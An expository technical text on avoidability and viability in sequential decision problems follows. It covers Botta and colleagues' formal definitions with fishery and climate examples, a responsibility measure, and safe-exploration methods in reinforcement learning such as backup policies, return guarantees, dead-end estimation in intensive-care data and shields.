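Botta and colleagues based their definition of avoidability on three intuitions. First, avoidability is relative to the present state, since a decision maker may be able to avoid something today but not tomorrow. Second, it concerns only reachable states, because there is no point in asking how to avoid something that cannot happen. Third, avoiding one state means ending up in another, so there must be an alternative state.

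Another of their examples illustrates the first intuition. It again has five columns, but the decision maker has a choice only in the middle column, c, where they can move to b or d. Column b leads to a, column d leads to e, and anyone who arrives in a or e stays there. From c at time 0, column e at time 2 is avoidable, because the decision maker can go to a instead. If they move to d, column e becomes unavoidable. The process can continue forever in either case, so checking viability alone would not detect that moving to d has removed an option.

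The formal definition considers a present state x and a future state x′ that is reachable from it. A state x″ is an *alternative* to x′ if it occurs at the same time as x′, is reachable from x, is viable for m steps, and is different from x′. In Idris, this becomes

`Alternative x m x′ x″ = (x″ ‘ReachableFrom‘ x, Viable m x″, Not (x″ = x′))`

Proving that x″ is an alternative therefore requires three proofs, one for each condition in the brackets. The types of x′ and x″ ensure that both states occur at the same time. The state x′ is *avoidable from* x if it has at least one alternative. If there are finitely many states and actions, a computer can usually check whether x′ is avoidable from x.

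In the five-column example with missing columns, column e is the only column that exists at time 3, so it is unavoidable from every earlier state that can reach it. Every process that lasts until time 3 must pass through this state, but that does not make it a bad one.

Botta and colleagues also discuss columns c and d at time 5, when columns a and b exist but are not reachable, and column e is reachable but a dead end. They conclude that c and d should count as unavoidable, at least in one sense of the word, because an alternative should be at least as viable as the state to be avoided.

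This conclusion holds if one treats c and d as a pair. But the formal definition compares individual states, and someone in column d at time 4 can avoid c by staying in d, or avoid d by moving to c. The definition does match the intuition for someone in column e at time 4. That person can reach only d or e at time 5, so the only alternative to d is a dead end.

In the emissions example, a bad world is avoidable from a good one, because a good world is also reachable at every later step. The government still cannot be certain of avoiding a bad world, since the world may turn bad even if emissions are frozen.

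### How viable the alternative must be

In the first version of the definition, if the state to be avoided, x′, was viable for n steps, the alternative, x″, had to be viable for n steps too. This condition prevents a decision maker from avoiding a tolerable state only to reach a dead end.

But sometimes people want to avoid a state because the process cannot continue from it. If x′ is a dead end, then n is 0, and any other dead end counts as an alternative. For example, someone who starts in column a can be in a, b or c at time 2, and all three are dead ends. In the first version, each is avoidable because they can choose a different dead end.

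Botta and colleagues therefore replaced n with a number m that advisers and decision makers can choose. If m is 1, the alternative must allow at least one more step, and none of the three dead ends is avoidable from column a. All three are avoidable from column b, because someone who starts there can reach column d by time 2. Setting m equal to n restores the original version.

The fish stock shows how the choice of m can affect the answer. Viability here counts the steps that can still be taken, including a final harvest that empties the sea. If every year is ordinary, a stock of 0 is therefore viable for 0 steps, a stock of 1 for one step, a stock of 2 for two steps, and a stock of 3 or more for any number of steps. The figures for stocks of 1 and 2 are one higher than in the earlier calculations, which counted only the years after which the stock was still acceptable.

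| Present stock | Stock to avoid next year | Other reachable stocks | Values of m for which it is avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 3 | all |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 3 | all |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 1 | 0 and 1 |

Suppose the stock is 2 and the fishers want to avoid a stock of 1 next year. They can do so only by taking both units now, which leaves a stock of 0. If m is 0, that is an acceptable alternative, so a stock of 1 is avoidable. If m is 1, the alternative must allow at least one more harvest, so a stock of 1 is unavoidable.

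The choice of m doesn't affect whether a stock of 0 in two years is avoidable. Starting from a stock of 2, the only way to fish for two years is to take 1 unit each year, which leaves a stock of 0. No other state is reachable in two years, so a stock of 0 is unavoidable even if m is 0. The fishers can also take both units in the first year, but then the process ends a year earlier.

The definition does not distinguish between good and bad states, so someone still has to decide which states are worth avoiding. In the last row of the table, for example, fishers with a stock of 3 can avoid having the same stock next year, but only by overfishing.

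A larger m never makes more states avoidable, because a state that is viable for m + 1 steps is also viable for m steps. Botta and colleagues want decision makers to try different values of m and see how the answer changes. A natural choice is the number of steps left in the plan. If the fishers plan for ten years and want to know whether they can avoid a certain stock in year two, they could set m to 8, so that they can complete the plan from the alternative stock.

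Uncertainty can also make a state avoidable for fewer values of m. If bad years can occur, a stock of 3 is viable for only three steps, because three bad years in a row would empty the sea. A stock of 1 next year is then avoidable from a present stock of 3 if m is at most 3, whereas in ordinary years it is avoidable for every m.

### How this differs from Aubin's viability

Aubin's theory and the 2017 theory both use the word "viable", although Botta and colleagues do not cite Aubin. For Aubin, a set is viable if the system can start anywhere in the set and stay there forever. Botta and colleagues call an individual state viable for a certain number of steps.

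The number of steps for which a state is viable provides information that the viability kernel leaves out. Stocks 1 and 2 both lie outside the kernel, but a stock of 2 allows one more harvest, which matters to a decision maker who needs time to find another source of income, for example. In a finite system whose rules do not change, the step counts also determine the kernel, which consists of the states that are viable for every number of steps. In the fishery, these are stocks 3, 4 and 5 in ordinary years.

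The available states and actions can also change from step to step in the 2017 theory, whereas Aubin's basic theorem concerns a fixed set. This is useful when a rule takes effect on a known date. For example, a new regulation might require the fishery to have a stock of at least 4 in year five. Stocks below 4 would then be missing from the list of states for that year, just as columns a to d are missing at time 3. Botta and colleagues mention in their companion paper that making time part of the state would have the same effect. They use "time" only for the number of decisions taken so far, so if the calendar date matters, it belongs in the state.

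Failure also means different things in the two theories. In Aubin's theory, the system fails when it leaves the acceptable set, even if it can still move. In the 2017 theory, it fails when no action is left. A fishery that can still operate after its stock falls below a legal minimum has failed only in the first sense.

We can express a limit in the 2017 theory by removing the unacceptable states and every action that might lead to them. If we remove stock 0 from the fishery, a stock of 1 has no available action and is viable for 0 steps, while a stock of 2 is viable for 1 step. These counts match those from Bertsekas's set recursion. They also match when bad years can occur, because both methods require an action to work for every possible outcome.

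The judgement about what is acceptable then becomes part of the lists of states and actions. Botta and colleagues do not think decision makers can draw up these lists alone, at least in climate research. They recommend that decision makers work closely with experts in the field and perhaps modellers.

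## Deciding avoidability, and where the definition falls short

A government that asks whether it can still avoid a future state wants a yes or no answer, but a precise definition does not ensure that anyone can find one. For example, two functions of a real number are equal if they have the same value at every point, but there are infinitely many points, and no general procedure can decide whether any two such functions are equal. Botta and colleagues therefore also worked out when a program can always tell whether a state is avoidable.

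### A search that always ends

A question is *decidable* if some procedure always produces either a proof that the answer is yes or a proof that it is no. Botta and colleagues showed that avoidability is decidable under three conditions. First, there are finitely many states at each time and finitely many actions in each state. Second, the program can check whether two states are the same. This condition restricts little, since decision makers who cannot tell states apart will struggle to follow any policy. Third, the program can search the possible outcomes of an action to check whether they include a given state and whether they all have a given property that the program can check.

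The argument repeatedly uses the fact that a program can find out whether any member of a finite set has a checkable property by checking each member in turn. The program checks viability by searching the actions and their possible outcomes, one step at a time until no steps are left. It checks reachability by searching the states one step earlier and their actions. To decide whether x′ is avoidable, it searches all states with the same time as x′ for one that meets the three conditions for an alternative.

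Suppose every year in the fishery is ordinary, the stock is 3, and the fishers want to avoid a stock of 1 next year, with m = 2. The program rejects stock 0 because it allows no harvest, stock 1 because it is the state to avoid, and stock 2 because no harvest leads there from 3. Stock 3 passes because the fishers can reach it by taking 1 unit and can then take 1 unit in each of the next two years. The program returns this stock and these harvests as proof. If no stock had passed, it would have returned a reason for rejecting each one.

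This search always ends, but it can take very long because the program checks viability afresh for every outcome of every action. With ten actions and five outcomes per action, each additional step multiplies the work by up to 50, so looking ten steps ahead can take about 10¹⁷ checks, or three years at a billion checks per second. The program can avoid repeating checks by storing in a table which states are viable for one step, then for two, and so on. A system with 1,000 states then needs 50,000 look-ups per step, or 500,000 for all ten steps. The reachability check can be just as slow, and the program can speed it up in the same way by marking the reachable states one step at a time, starting from the present state.

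### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Botta and colleagues suggest that such a test could be useful in negotiations, because the parties could check the answer without trusting the programmer. *Responsibility Under Uncertainty* (Botta, Brede and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that formal methods are the only source of guarantees in climate policy, because nobody can test the advice empirically before following it.

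But the guarantee covers only the step from the model to the conclusion. If 2 units of fish left in the water do not grow to 3, the fishers go out of business even though the proof that a stock of 3 is viable is correct. A proof can also rest on assumptions that the programmer has told Idris to accept. In an introductory example, Botta and colleagues assume that (x · y) · z equals x · (y · z) for the decimal numbers a computer works with, but rounding sometimes makes this false. This risk does not affect the avoidability test, which compares states and does no arithmetic with decimals.

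The definition of avoidability has two weaknesses that allow a correct proof to establish something other than what the decision maker wanted to know. Botta and colleagues do not discuss them, but both follow from the formulas.

### When chance does the avoiding

An alternative has to be reachable through at least one possible outcome, so it counts even if it can come about only by luck.

Suppose a law fixes the harvest at 1 unit and bad years can occur. From a stock of 3, next year's stock will be 3 in an ordinary year and 2 in a bad one. A stock of 3 is reachable, differs from 2, and is viable for three steps. A stock of 2 therefore counts as avoidable for any m up to 3, even though the fishers have no choice and only the weather determines next year's stock.

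When the transition function is deterministic, the decision maker can choose to avoid an avoidable state, because two different states can be reachable at the same time only if different actions lead to them. When outcomes are uncertain, "avoidable" means only that something else might happen. A negative answer is more useful to a government, because if a state is unavoidable even for m = 0, no other state is reachable at that time.

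### When the alternative is just as bad

The alternative must differ from the state to avoid, but it need not be better. Suppose a government wants to avoid 3 degrees of warming in 2100, and the only reachable levels are 3.0 and 3.1 degrees. Each level is avoidable because the other is an alternative, but warming of at least 3 degrees is certain. This happens more often when the model divides the states more finely, because nearly every state then has an almost identical neighbour.

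A larger m does not necessarily help. It excludes alternatives from which the process soon ends, but many harms do not end the process. For example, a government in a much hotter world can still make decisions every year.

### Avoidance with a guarantee

Both weaknesses disappear if we ask about a set of bad states instead of a single one, and require a policy that works whatever happens. Let B be a set of states k steps from now. B is *avoidable with guarantee* if some policy ensures that, for every possible outcome, the state at that time is outside B and viable for m steps. One can calculate this backwards from the chosen time:

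G₀ = all states outside B that are viable for m steps,
Gⱼ = all states from which some action leads into Gⱼ₋₁ whatever outcome occurs.

B is avoidable with guarantee if the present state is in Gₖ. The recursion for Gₖ is the worst-case recursion of Bertsekas and Rhodes, except that it excludes the bad states only at the chosen time. Equivalently, one can remove B at that time, as one does to express a limit in the 2017 theory. B is then avoidable with guarantee exactly if the present state is still viable for k + m steps, so the same finite search can decide the question.

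The two definitions often disagree in the fishery when bad years can occur:

| Present stock and harvest rule | Stocks to avoid next year | 2017 definition | With guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, harvest fixed at 1 | 2 | avoidable for m up to 3 | not avoidable |
| 3, any harvest | 2 | avoidable for m up to 3 | avoidable for m up to 1 |
| 3, any harvest | 0, 1 and 2 | each avoidable for m up to 3 | not avoidable |
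| 4, any harvest | 0, 1 and 2 | each avoidable for m up to 4 | avoidable for m up to 3 |

In the second row, the fishers can be sure of avoiding a stock of 2 only by taking 2 units, which leaves a stock of 1. Anyone worried about a stock of 2 should therefore include all worse stocks in B, as in the third row.

The new definition also gives the answer that Botta and colleagues wanted for columns c and d at time 5 in their example with missing columns. If B contains both columns and m is 1, they are unavoidable.

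The guarantee holds only at the chosen time. A policy that lets warming exceed 2 degrees in 2060 but brings it back below 2 degrees by 2100 still avoids the excess in 2100. Avoiding it throughout requires excluding the bad states at every step.

Requiring a guarantee can also be too strict. In the emissions example, no policy is guaranteed to avoid a bad world, because the world may turn bad even if the government freezes emissions. One can instead look for a policy that succeeds with at least some chosen probability, as in stochastic viability, an option Botta and colleagues mention in passing.

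### Rewards of 0 and 1

We can also use the crude rewards that Botta and colleagues suggested, 0 for states to avoid and 1 for all others, to decide whether avoidance is possible. Suppose the plan has n steps and we score each policy by its lowest possible total reward. If the best policy scores n, it never enters a bad state, whatever happens. If it scores less, no policy can guarantee avoidance, because a policy that did would score n.

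An expected total of n proves the same thing in a finite system. No course of events can earn more than n, so the expected total is n only if every course of events with positive probability earns n.

If the highest expected total is below n, the method selects the policy with the fewest expected visits to bad states, which may not be the policy most likely to avoid them entirely. For example, suppose that over ten steps one policy is certain to visit a bad state exactly once, while another has an 80 percent chance of never visiting one and a 20 percent chance of being stuck in one for all ten steps. The expected totals are 9 and 8, so the method selects the first policy. Minimizing expected visits may be reasonable when the bad states are days of bad air, but not when they are nuclear accidents.

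The remedy is to multiply the rewards instead of adding them, as in the earlier calculation of the fishery's chance of survival. The expected product is 0 for the first policy and 0.8 for the second. Botta and colleagues' theory lets the user choose how to combine rewards. If only one point in time matters, the user can still add the rewards but set those at all other steps to 0. The expected total is then the probability of avoiding the bad states at that time.

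### Levity and vulnerability

Botta and colleagues hoped that avoidability would also help make other ideas in climate policy precise, such as *levity*, which Friederike Otto and Anders Levermann proposed in 2011. As Botta and colleagues summarize it, a future state has high levity if it is potentially very harmful and easy to avoid, and policies should try to avoid such states first. They suggest calling one state more avoidable than another if it has more alternatives, and giving low rewards to states that are both very harmful and highly avoidable.

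However, counting alternatives hardly distinguishes between states at the same time step. The alternatives to a state are the other reachable states that are viable for m steps, so the counts for any two states differ by at most one. For example, if the stock is 5, every year is ordinary and m is 2, the sufficiently viable stocks for next year are 3, 4 and 5. Stocks 0 and 1 then have three alternatives each, while stocks 3, 4 and 5 have two. Levity would therefore depend almost entirely on the estimate of harm, which is the kind of number the theory is meant to avoid.

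Work on *vulnerability* starts directly from harm. Ionescu, Hinkel and Klein argue that a statement about vulnerability is accurate only if it specifies what is vulnerable, what it is vulnerable to, and which preferences are used to judge the outcome. Ionescu also introduced the condition that any measure of possible future harm should fall only if at least one outcome becomes less harmful. Botta and colleagues use the same condition in their proof that backward induction finds the best policy.

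The average and the worst case satisfy this condition, but the most likely harm does not. Suppose a flood has three possible outcomes. One has a probability of 40 percent and causes no damage, and the other two each have a probability of 30 percent and cause 5 units of damage. The most likely damage is 5, with a total probability of 60 percent. If the damage in one of these two outcomes rises to 6, the most likely damage falls to 0, although the situation has become worse.

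Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant (2015), in *Vulnerability*, likewise define vulnerability as a measure of potential future harm, in a system that is controllable but subject to chance. Vulnerability therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. With the same stock, a fishery that takes 3 units a year is more vulnerable than one that takes 1.

### How much a decision matters

In their 2023 paper, Botta and colleagues used the theory to measure how much a decision matters. Their example treats humanity as a single decision maker who chooses once a decade whether to start a "green" transition or delay it. The model has eight states, which differ in whether the transition has started, whether the economy is strong or weak, and whether the world is committed to severe climate impacts. At first, the transition has not started, the economy is strong, and the world is uncommitted.

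| Event within a decade | Probability |
|---|---|
| The decision to start or delay takes effect | 90% |
| A strong economy weakens as the transition starts | 70% |
| A weak economy stays weak as the transition starts | 90% |
| A strong economy weakens in any other decade | 30% |
| A weak economy stays weak in any other decade | 70% |
| The world becomes committed, with the transition under way | 10% |
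| The world becomes committed, without a transition, in the first decade | 30% |
| The same in a later decade | 70% |

Nobody can reverse the transition once it has started, and a committed world stays committed. The probabilities are illustrative.

Neither definition of avoidability is much use here. All eight states are reachable within a decade and every state has an available action, so by the 2017 definition every state is avoidable for every m. This would be true even if decisions had no effect on what happens. But no policy can guarantee that the world stays uncommitted, because the risk is at least 10 percent per decade.

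Botta and colleagues therefore compare decisions by their expected results. A decade earns a reward of 1 if it ends with a strong economy and an uncommitted world, and 0 otherwise. Let v be the expected total if the decision maker takes the best decision now, and v′ the expected total if they take the worst one, assuming the best decisions afterwards in both cases. Their measure of responsibility is

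R = (v − v′) / v,

or 0 if v is 0. R is also 0 if there is only one option or if the decision has no effect, in line with the principle that nobody is responsible for what they cannot influence.

If only the next one or two decades count, delaying is best because starting the transition usually weakens the economy. If three or more count, starting now is best. Over seven decades, starting now yields an expected 2.02 good decades and delaying yields 1.67, so R is 0.173, which means the wrong decision loses about 17 percent of the expected good decades.

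These results depend on a valuation, even though the rewards are only 0 and 1. A decade with a weak economy is scored the same as a decade in a committed world, and a decade with both problems is scored no worse than a decade with one. If avoiding commitment were the only goal, starting at once would be best even when looking only one decade ahead, because the chance of staying uncommitted is 88 percent after a decision to start and 72 percent after a decision to delay. Botta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method shows how the importance of a decision depends on the goal.

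They also varied the chance that a decision to start takes effect:

| Chance that a decision to start takes effect | R now | R a decade later, in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.155 | 0.581 |
| 90% | 0.173 | 0.567 |
| 60% | 0.199 | 0.504 |
| 50% | 0.195 | 0.469 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.230 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

Today's decision matters more when it has a 50 percent chance of taking effect than when it is certain to, because the next generation's attempt to make up for a missed start may also fail. In a recalculation of the model, a missed start means 0.81 fewer good decades when decisions take effect half the time, compared with 0.36 fewer when they always do.

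Botta and colleagues conclude that it is rational to do the right thing even when success is unlikely. In their model, however, a failed attempt carries no penalty. Deciding to start a transition is therefore best whenever it gives the transition more than a 10 percent chance of starting, which is the chance it has after a decision to delay. If failed attempts used up money or political support, the conclusion might not hold.

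In the last column, the next generation's decision seems to matter more than today's, mainly because the assumed risk of delay jumps from 30 to 70 percent after the first decade. Botta and colleagues reply that the next generation may not face the same choice, since the economy may have weakened or the world may already be committed. They add that it is especially unlikely to face the same choice if the present generation delays, but their own probabilities imply the opposite. The chance of being in the same state a decade later is 44 percent after a decision to delay and 5 percent after a decision to start.

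The measure also gives no way to divide responsibility among many countries or voters. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) addresses this problem with measures that assign responsibility generously, so that fewer bad outcomes are nobody's responsibility, but these measures sometimes assign too much. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) describes a case in which one has to accept either an outcome for which nobody is responsible or a person who is responsible whatever they do.

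## Dead ends, shields and recoverable exploration in reinforcement learning, from 2008

The methods described so far need a known transition function. In *reinforcement learning*, a program (the "agent") starts without one and learns a policy by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the next state and a reward, and adjusts its policy. In *Q-learning*, a common version, the agent keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the total reward it can collect if it takes action a in state x and acts well afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

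Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ],

where r is the reward, x′ the next state, γ the discount factor, and α a step size between 0 and 1.

An agent has to try an action to find out whether it is better than it looks. Many agents therefore sometimes pick an action at random, which conflicts with avoiding failure. For example, if a program manages the fishery in ordinary years with a stock of 3, it may have already learned to take 1 unit. If it still picks a random harvest 10 percent of the time, it has a 6.7 percent chance of dooming the stock each year, or about a 50 percent chance within ten years. The program gets no warning, because a doomed stock still yields a catch.

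### Exploring a gas turbine

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues studied safe exploration for industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They call a transition "fatal" if its reward is below a threshold, and a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. Viability theory would call supercritical states doomed.

Their example is a simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high fuel levels a humming in the combustion chamber builds up and can damage the turbine. At each step the agent can change the fuel level by 0.05, and the humming is then multiplied by twice the new level. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 3, the reward is 2.9, far above the fatal threshold of −1. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step, the humming rises to 5.1, 8.2 and 12.2, and the third step is fatal.

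Hans and colleagues give the agent a backup policy that leads back to familiar, safe states. Before trying a new action, the agent estimates the lowest reward that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the backup policy. An existing plant controller can serve as the backup if it is safe. Otherwise the agent can learn one from

Q(x, a) = minₓ′ min{ r, maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) },

which is essentially the recursion for the safety function S in worst-case control, with the reward in place of g. In two simulated experiments, the agent explored much of the safe region without a fatal transition. Policies learned from the resulting data earned average rewards of 1.132 to 1.166, where 1.166 is the optimum. In the second experiment, the backup policy came from only 324 recorded transitions. It was less safe, so the agent rejected actions unnecessarily early and explored less.

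### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that this kind of method relies on a best estimate of the transitions and ignores how uncertain the estimate is. They also defined safety differently, requiring that the agent can probably return to where it was. Most theories of exploration assume that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo every mistake, but an agent flying a helicopter cannot undo a crash.

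Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy such that

P(the agent gets from its state at time T back to its home state) ≥ δ.

The probability covers chance events, the recall time, and the agent's uncertainty about the transition function. The return policy must be fixed in advance, because having some way back in every possible world is not enough if the agent does not know which world it is in.

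The agent also cannot rely on average transition probabilities. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, and a rover assigns each possibility a probability of one half. In the average model, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying will eventually get up, but in reality it has a 50 percent chance of being stuck forever.

A list of permitted states and actions is not enough either. If each crossing has a one in ten chance of destroying the rover, two crossings are acceptable at δ = 0.8, because the rover survives both with probability 0.81, but three are not. A list could express this only if the state included the number of crossings.

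Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from the standard hard problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of clauses, each offering three ways to satisfy it. They turn each clause into a gate on the agent's way home, with three passages, each open only if its condition is true. The agent has some chance of returning if and only if some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause, so a general method for finding safe policies would also solve the original problem.

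Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It uses average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If a move either always works or never does, and p is the probability that it always works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), about twice as large as necessary. The algorithm first finds the best way back from every state, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition.

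They tested it on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 by 1 kilometres, using real elevation data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. After 15,000 steps, the results were as follows:

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
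| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety condition soon got stuck in a crater, so the cautious rovers learned more. A rover that used the average model with δ = 0.98 did as badly as the one without a safety condition. The results cover a single area, so they are weak evidence about which safety level is best. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the current position as the new home, so δ limits the risk of each plan but not of the whole expedition.

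Being able to return is neither necessary nor sufficient for never failing. In ordinary years, fishers who reduce the stock from 5 to 3 can fish forever but can never get back to 5. Conversely, the fleet with fixed costs can bring a stock of 0.28 back to a viable level, but only by failing to cover its costs for a while. Recoverability does imply viability if the agent is certain to reach a viable home state without passing through a failure state.

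*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees for deterministic problems with less computation. Its agent starts from a few states known to be safe and cautiously expands that set. The test again used a rover on an unknown map.

### Learning the probability of failure

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn which actions lead to "dead ends". These are states from which the process will reach an undesired final state with probability one, whichever of the available actions the agent takes. They assume that the agent gets a signal when it enters an undesired final state, but not when it enters a dead end.

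Dead ends are especially troublesome when the reward is far away, such as at the end of a narrow bridge. If the bridge takes 20 steps to cross and half of the actions at each step lead off it, an agent that acts at random gets across about once in a million attempts.

Let f(x, a) be the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state x. It satisfies

f(x, a) = Σ p(x′ | x, a) m(x′),

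where m(x′) is 1 if x′ is a failure state, 0 if the process has ended well, and minₐ′ f(x′, a′) otherwise. The agent can learn f by Q-learning with a separate reward of −1 for failure and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The learned values are then −f, and the reward for the task plays no part.

Fatemi and colleagues want exploration to satisfy a condition they call *security*: if an action leads directly to failure or to a dead end with probability at least λ, the agent should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. The agent cannot check this directly, because it does not know which states are dead ends. But m is 1 in every failure state and every dead end, and at least 0 elsewhere. So if d is the probability that the action leads directly to failure or to a dead end, f(x, a) is at least d. An agent that chooses each action with a probability of at most

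1 − f(x, a)

therefore chooses it with a probability of at most 1 − d, which is at most 1 − λ whenever d is at least λ.

Suppose fishers with a stock of 5 want to last four years, and each year is bad with probability 0.1. The cap on each first harvest is its chance of success from the earlier calculation. The fishers may therefore take 3 units up to 81 percent of the time, but never 4 or 5.

The cap rules out actions that are certain to fail but does not force the agent to be careful. If four actions each fail with a probability of 75 percent and a fifth is safe, the agent can respect every cap by choosing each of the four risky actions a quarter of the time, and it then fails three times out of four. In a dead end, all the caps are 0, so no policy can respect them.

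The definition of a dead end is useful only if the process can end well, as a game or a hospital stay can. If bad years can occur and the fishers have no end date in mind, every fish stock is a dead end, because the fish will eventually run out with probability one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses a similar function to decide when to correct the agent's action. The function discounts future failures, so its lowest achievable value is 0 in a safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in a dead end from which failure follows within H steps. A threshold between these numbers separates the two kinds of state. For γ = 0.95 and H = 20, the threshold must be below 0.38. An earlier method measured risk under the agent's current task policy, so it could mistake safe but little-explored states for dead ends.

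### Flagging patients in intensive care

Doctors cannot try treatments at random to find out which are fatal, but hospitals have records of what happened to past patients. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applied the theory to records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The data contain 44 variables, averaged over four-hour periods, and 25 possible treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

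One neural network summarized each patient's history as a state. For each treatment, a second network estimated −f, the negative of the lowest achievable probability of death, and a third estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues took the median of each estimate over the 25 treatments in each state. They raised a red flag when the medians fell below −0.25 for death and 0.75 for recovery, and a yellow flag when they fell below −0.15 and 0.85. They chose the red thresholds to keep both false alarms and missed cases low.

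They then tested the networks on 282 patients who had died and 2,660 who had survived, none of whom they had used for training:

| Finding | Patients who died | False alarms or survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments flagged as harmful 24 hours before death | more than 12% | 0.6% |
| Patients classified as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Patients with a red flag for more than about eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

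The estimates also began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the first flag. At that time, other treatments had better estimates than the ones the patients received.

Most deaths came without an early warning of a dead end, and the false alarms matter because far more patients survive than die. If the percentages for 48 hours apply to everyone in the test, about eight flagged patients died and about five survived, so death was avoidable for those five. A red flag requires an estimated risk of only about 25 percent, whereas the risk in a true dead end is 100 percent. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors not to read the flags as exact dead ends or use them to deny anyone treatment.

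No one can tell from the records what would have happened under a different treatment. Doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so a treatment may look dangerous because of who received it. Fatemi and colleagues reply that the patients who died and those who survived looked very similar before the first flag. But they had selected both groups when the estimates crossed the same thresholds, which makes some similarity likely. The patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

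The outcome is also a problem, because the study counts the last record of a patient who died as death even when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. It cites doctors' notes about moving a patient to "comfort measures only" as confirmation that dead ends exist. The doctors in these cases saw no hope, but once they stop treatment, nobody can find out whether they were right. Nobody had tested the networks at another hospital, and no doctors had reviewed which treatments the networks flagged as ones to avoid.

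### When different states look the same

Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, argued that reward estimates are a poor basis for learning to avoid harm when the agent has only an incomplete description of its situation, such as a patient's chart. In his example, an agent repeatedly chooses between action a, which always earns 1, and action b, which earns 5 the first 800 times, −10 the next 800, then 5 again, and so on. The agent sees the same state throughout and cannot tell which phase it is in.

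With a fixed step size of 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.5, the Q-learning estimate for b never converges, settling near 10 in the good phases and near −9 in the bad ones. If the step size shrinks in the right way, the estimate reflects the average of −2.5, and the agent prefers a. But Ameloot notes that it is hard to know how fast the step size should shrink, and that shrinking it makes the agent less able to adapt. Even with the right rate, the agent would accept the harm if the good phases gave a reward of 15 instead of 5, because the average for b would then be 2.5.

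Ameloot's alternative, *A-learning*, replaces the reward with a yes-or-no signal for harm. The agent sees only certain features of the state and starts with a list of every pair of a feature and an action. Whenever an action leads to harm, or to a state where no action is left on the list, the agent permanently deletes the pairs that join that action to the features it saw when acting, then starts again. The agent thus carries out a version of Bertsekas's set recursion by trial and error, with features in place of states.

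The list is finite and only gets shorter, so it eventually stops changing. Ameloot proved that if some combinations of features and actions are safe wherever they apply and together let the agent continue forever from a starting state, the agent never deletes them. Ameloot also proved that if the final list still contains any action for a starting state, the agent avoids harm in all later attempts from that state. But the agent generally cannot tell whether the list is final.

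An agent with partial observation may give up viable states. Suppose the fishers can distinguish only a "low" stock (1 to 3) from a "high" one (4 or 5), and all years are ordinary. Taking 1 unit from a stock of 1 empties the sea, so after enough trials they delete this harvest for all low stocks. They delete the larger harvests from low stocks too. In the end, the only combination left is to take 1 unit from a high stock. A stock of 3 could support a harvest of 1 unit forever, but the fishers can't distinguish it from stocks that are doomed.

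An agent using A-learning also learns about harm only by causing it, and someone then has to rescue the agent, for example by lifting a robot out of a pit. A single accident rules out an action permanently, however rare such accidents are. If bad years can occur in the fishery, the list will eventually be empty, like the worst-case kernel.

### Shields

An agent need not discover dangerous actions by accident if someone already knows roughly which ones they are. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a program called a "shield" between the agent and its environment. The user states the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the valve never closes before the pump has stopped". An algorithm uses these requirements and a simplified model of the environment to compute which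 actions are allowed in each situation, and the shield prevents the agent from taking any others.

If the requirement is never to enter a failure state, the least restrictive shield is the table of viability-preserving actions. Requirements about the order of events can take the same form if the state also records which events have happened.

The shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so engineers can combine it with a neural network that nobody fully understands. It can also make learning faster, since the agent has fewer actions to try. In the fishery, it removes 6 of the 12 possible harvests from stocks of 3 to 5. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, agents with a shield did at least as well as those without one, and in most cases learned better.

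They say the main drawback is the need for a model. The model can be much simpler than the environment, but it must be right about which actions are dangerous. If the fishers compute their table only for ordinary years, but 10 percent of years are bad, a fishery with a stock of 3 has a 10 percent chance each year of falling to 2, where the table allows no harvest. If the fishers include bad years and require certainty, the table allows no harvest at any stock.

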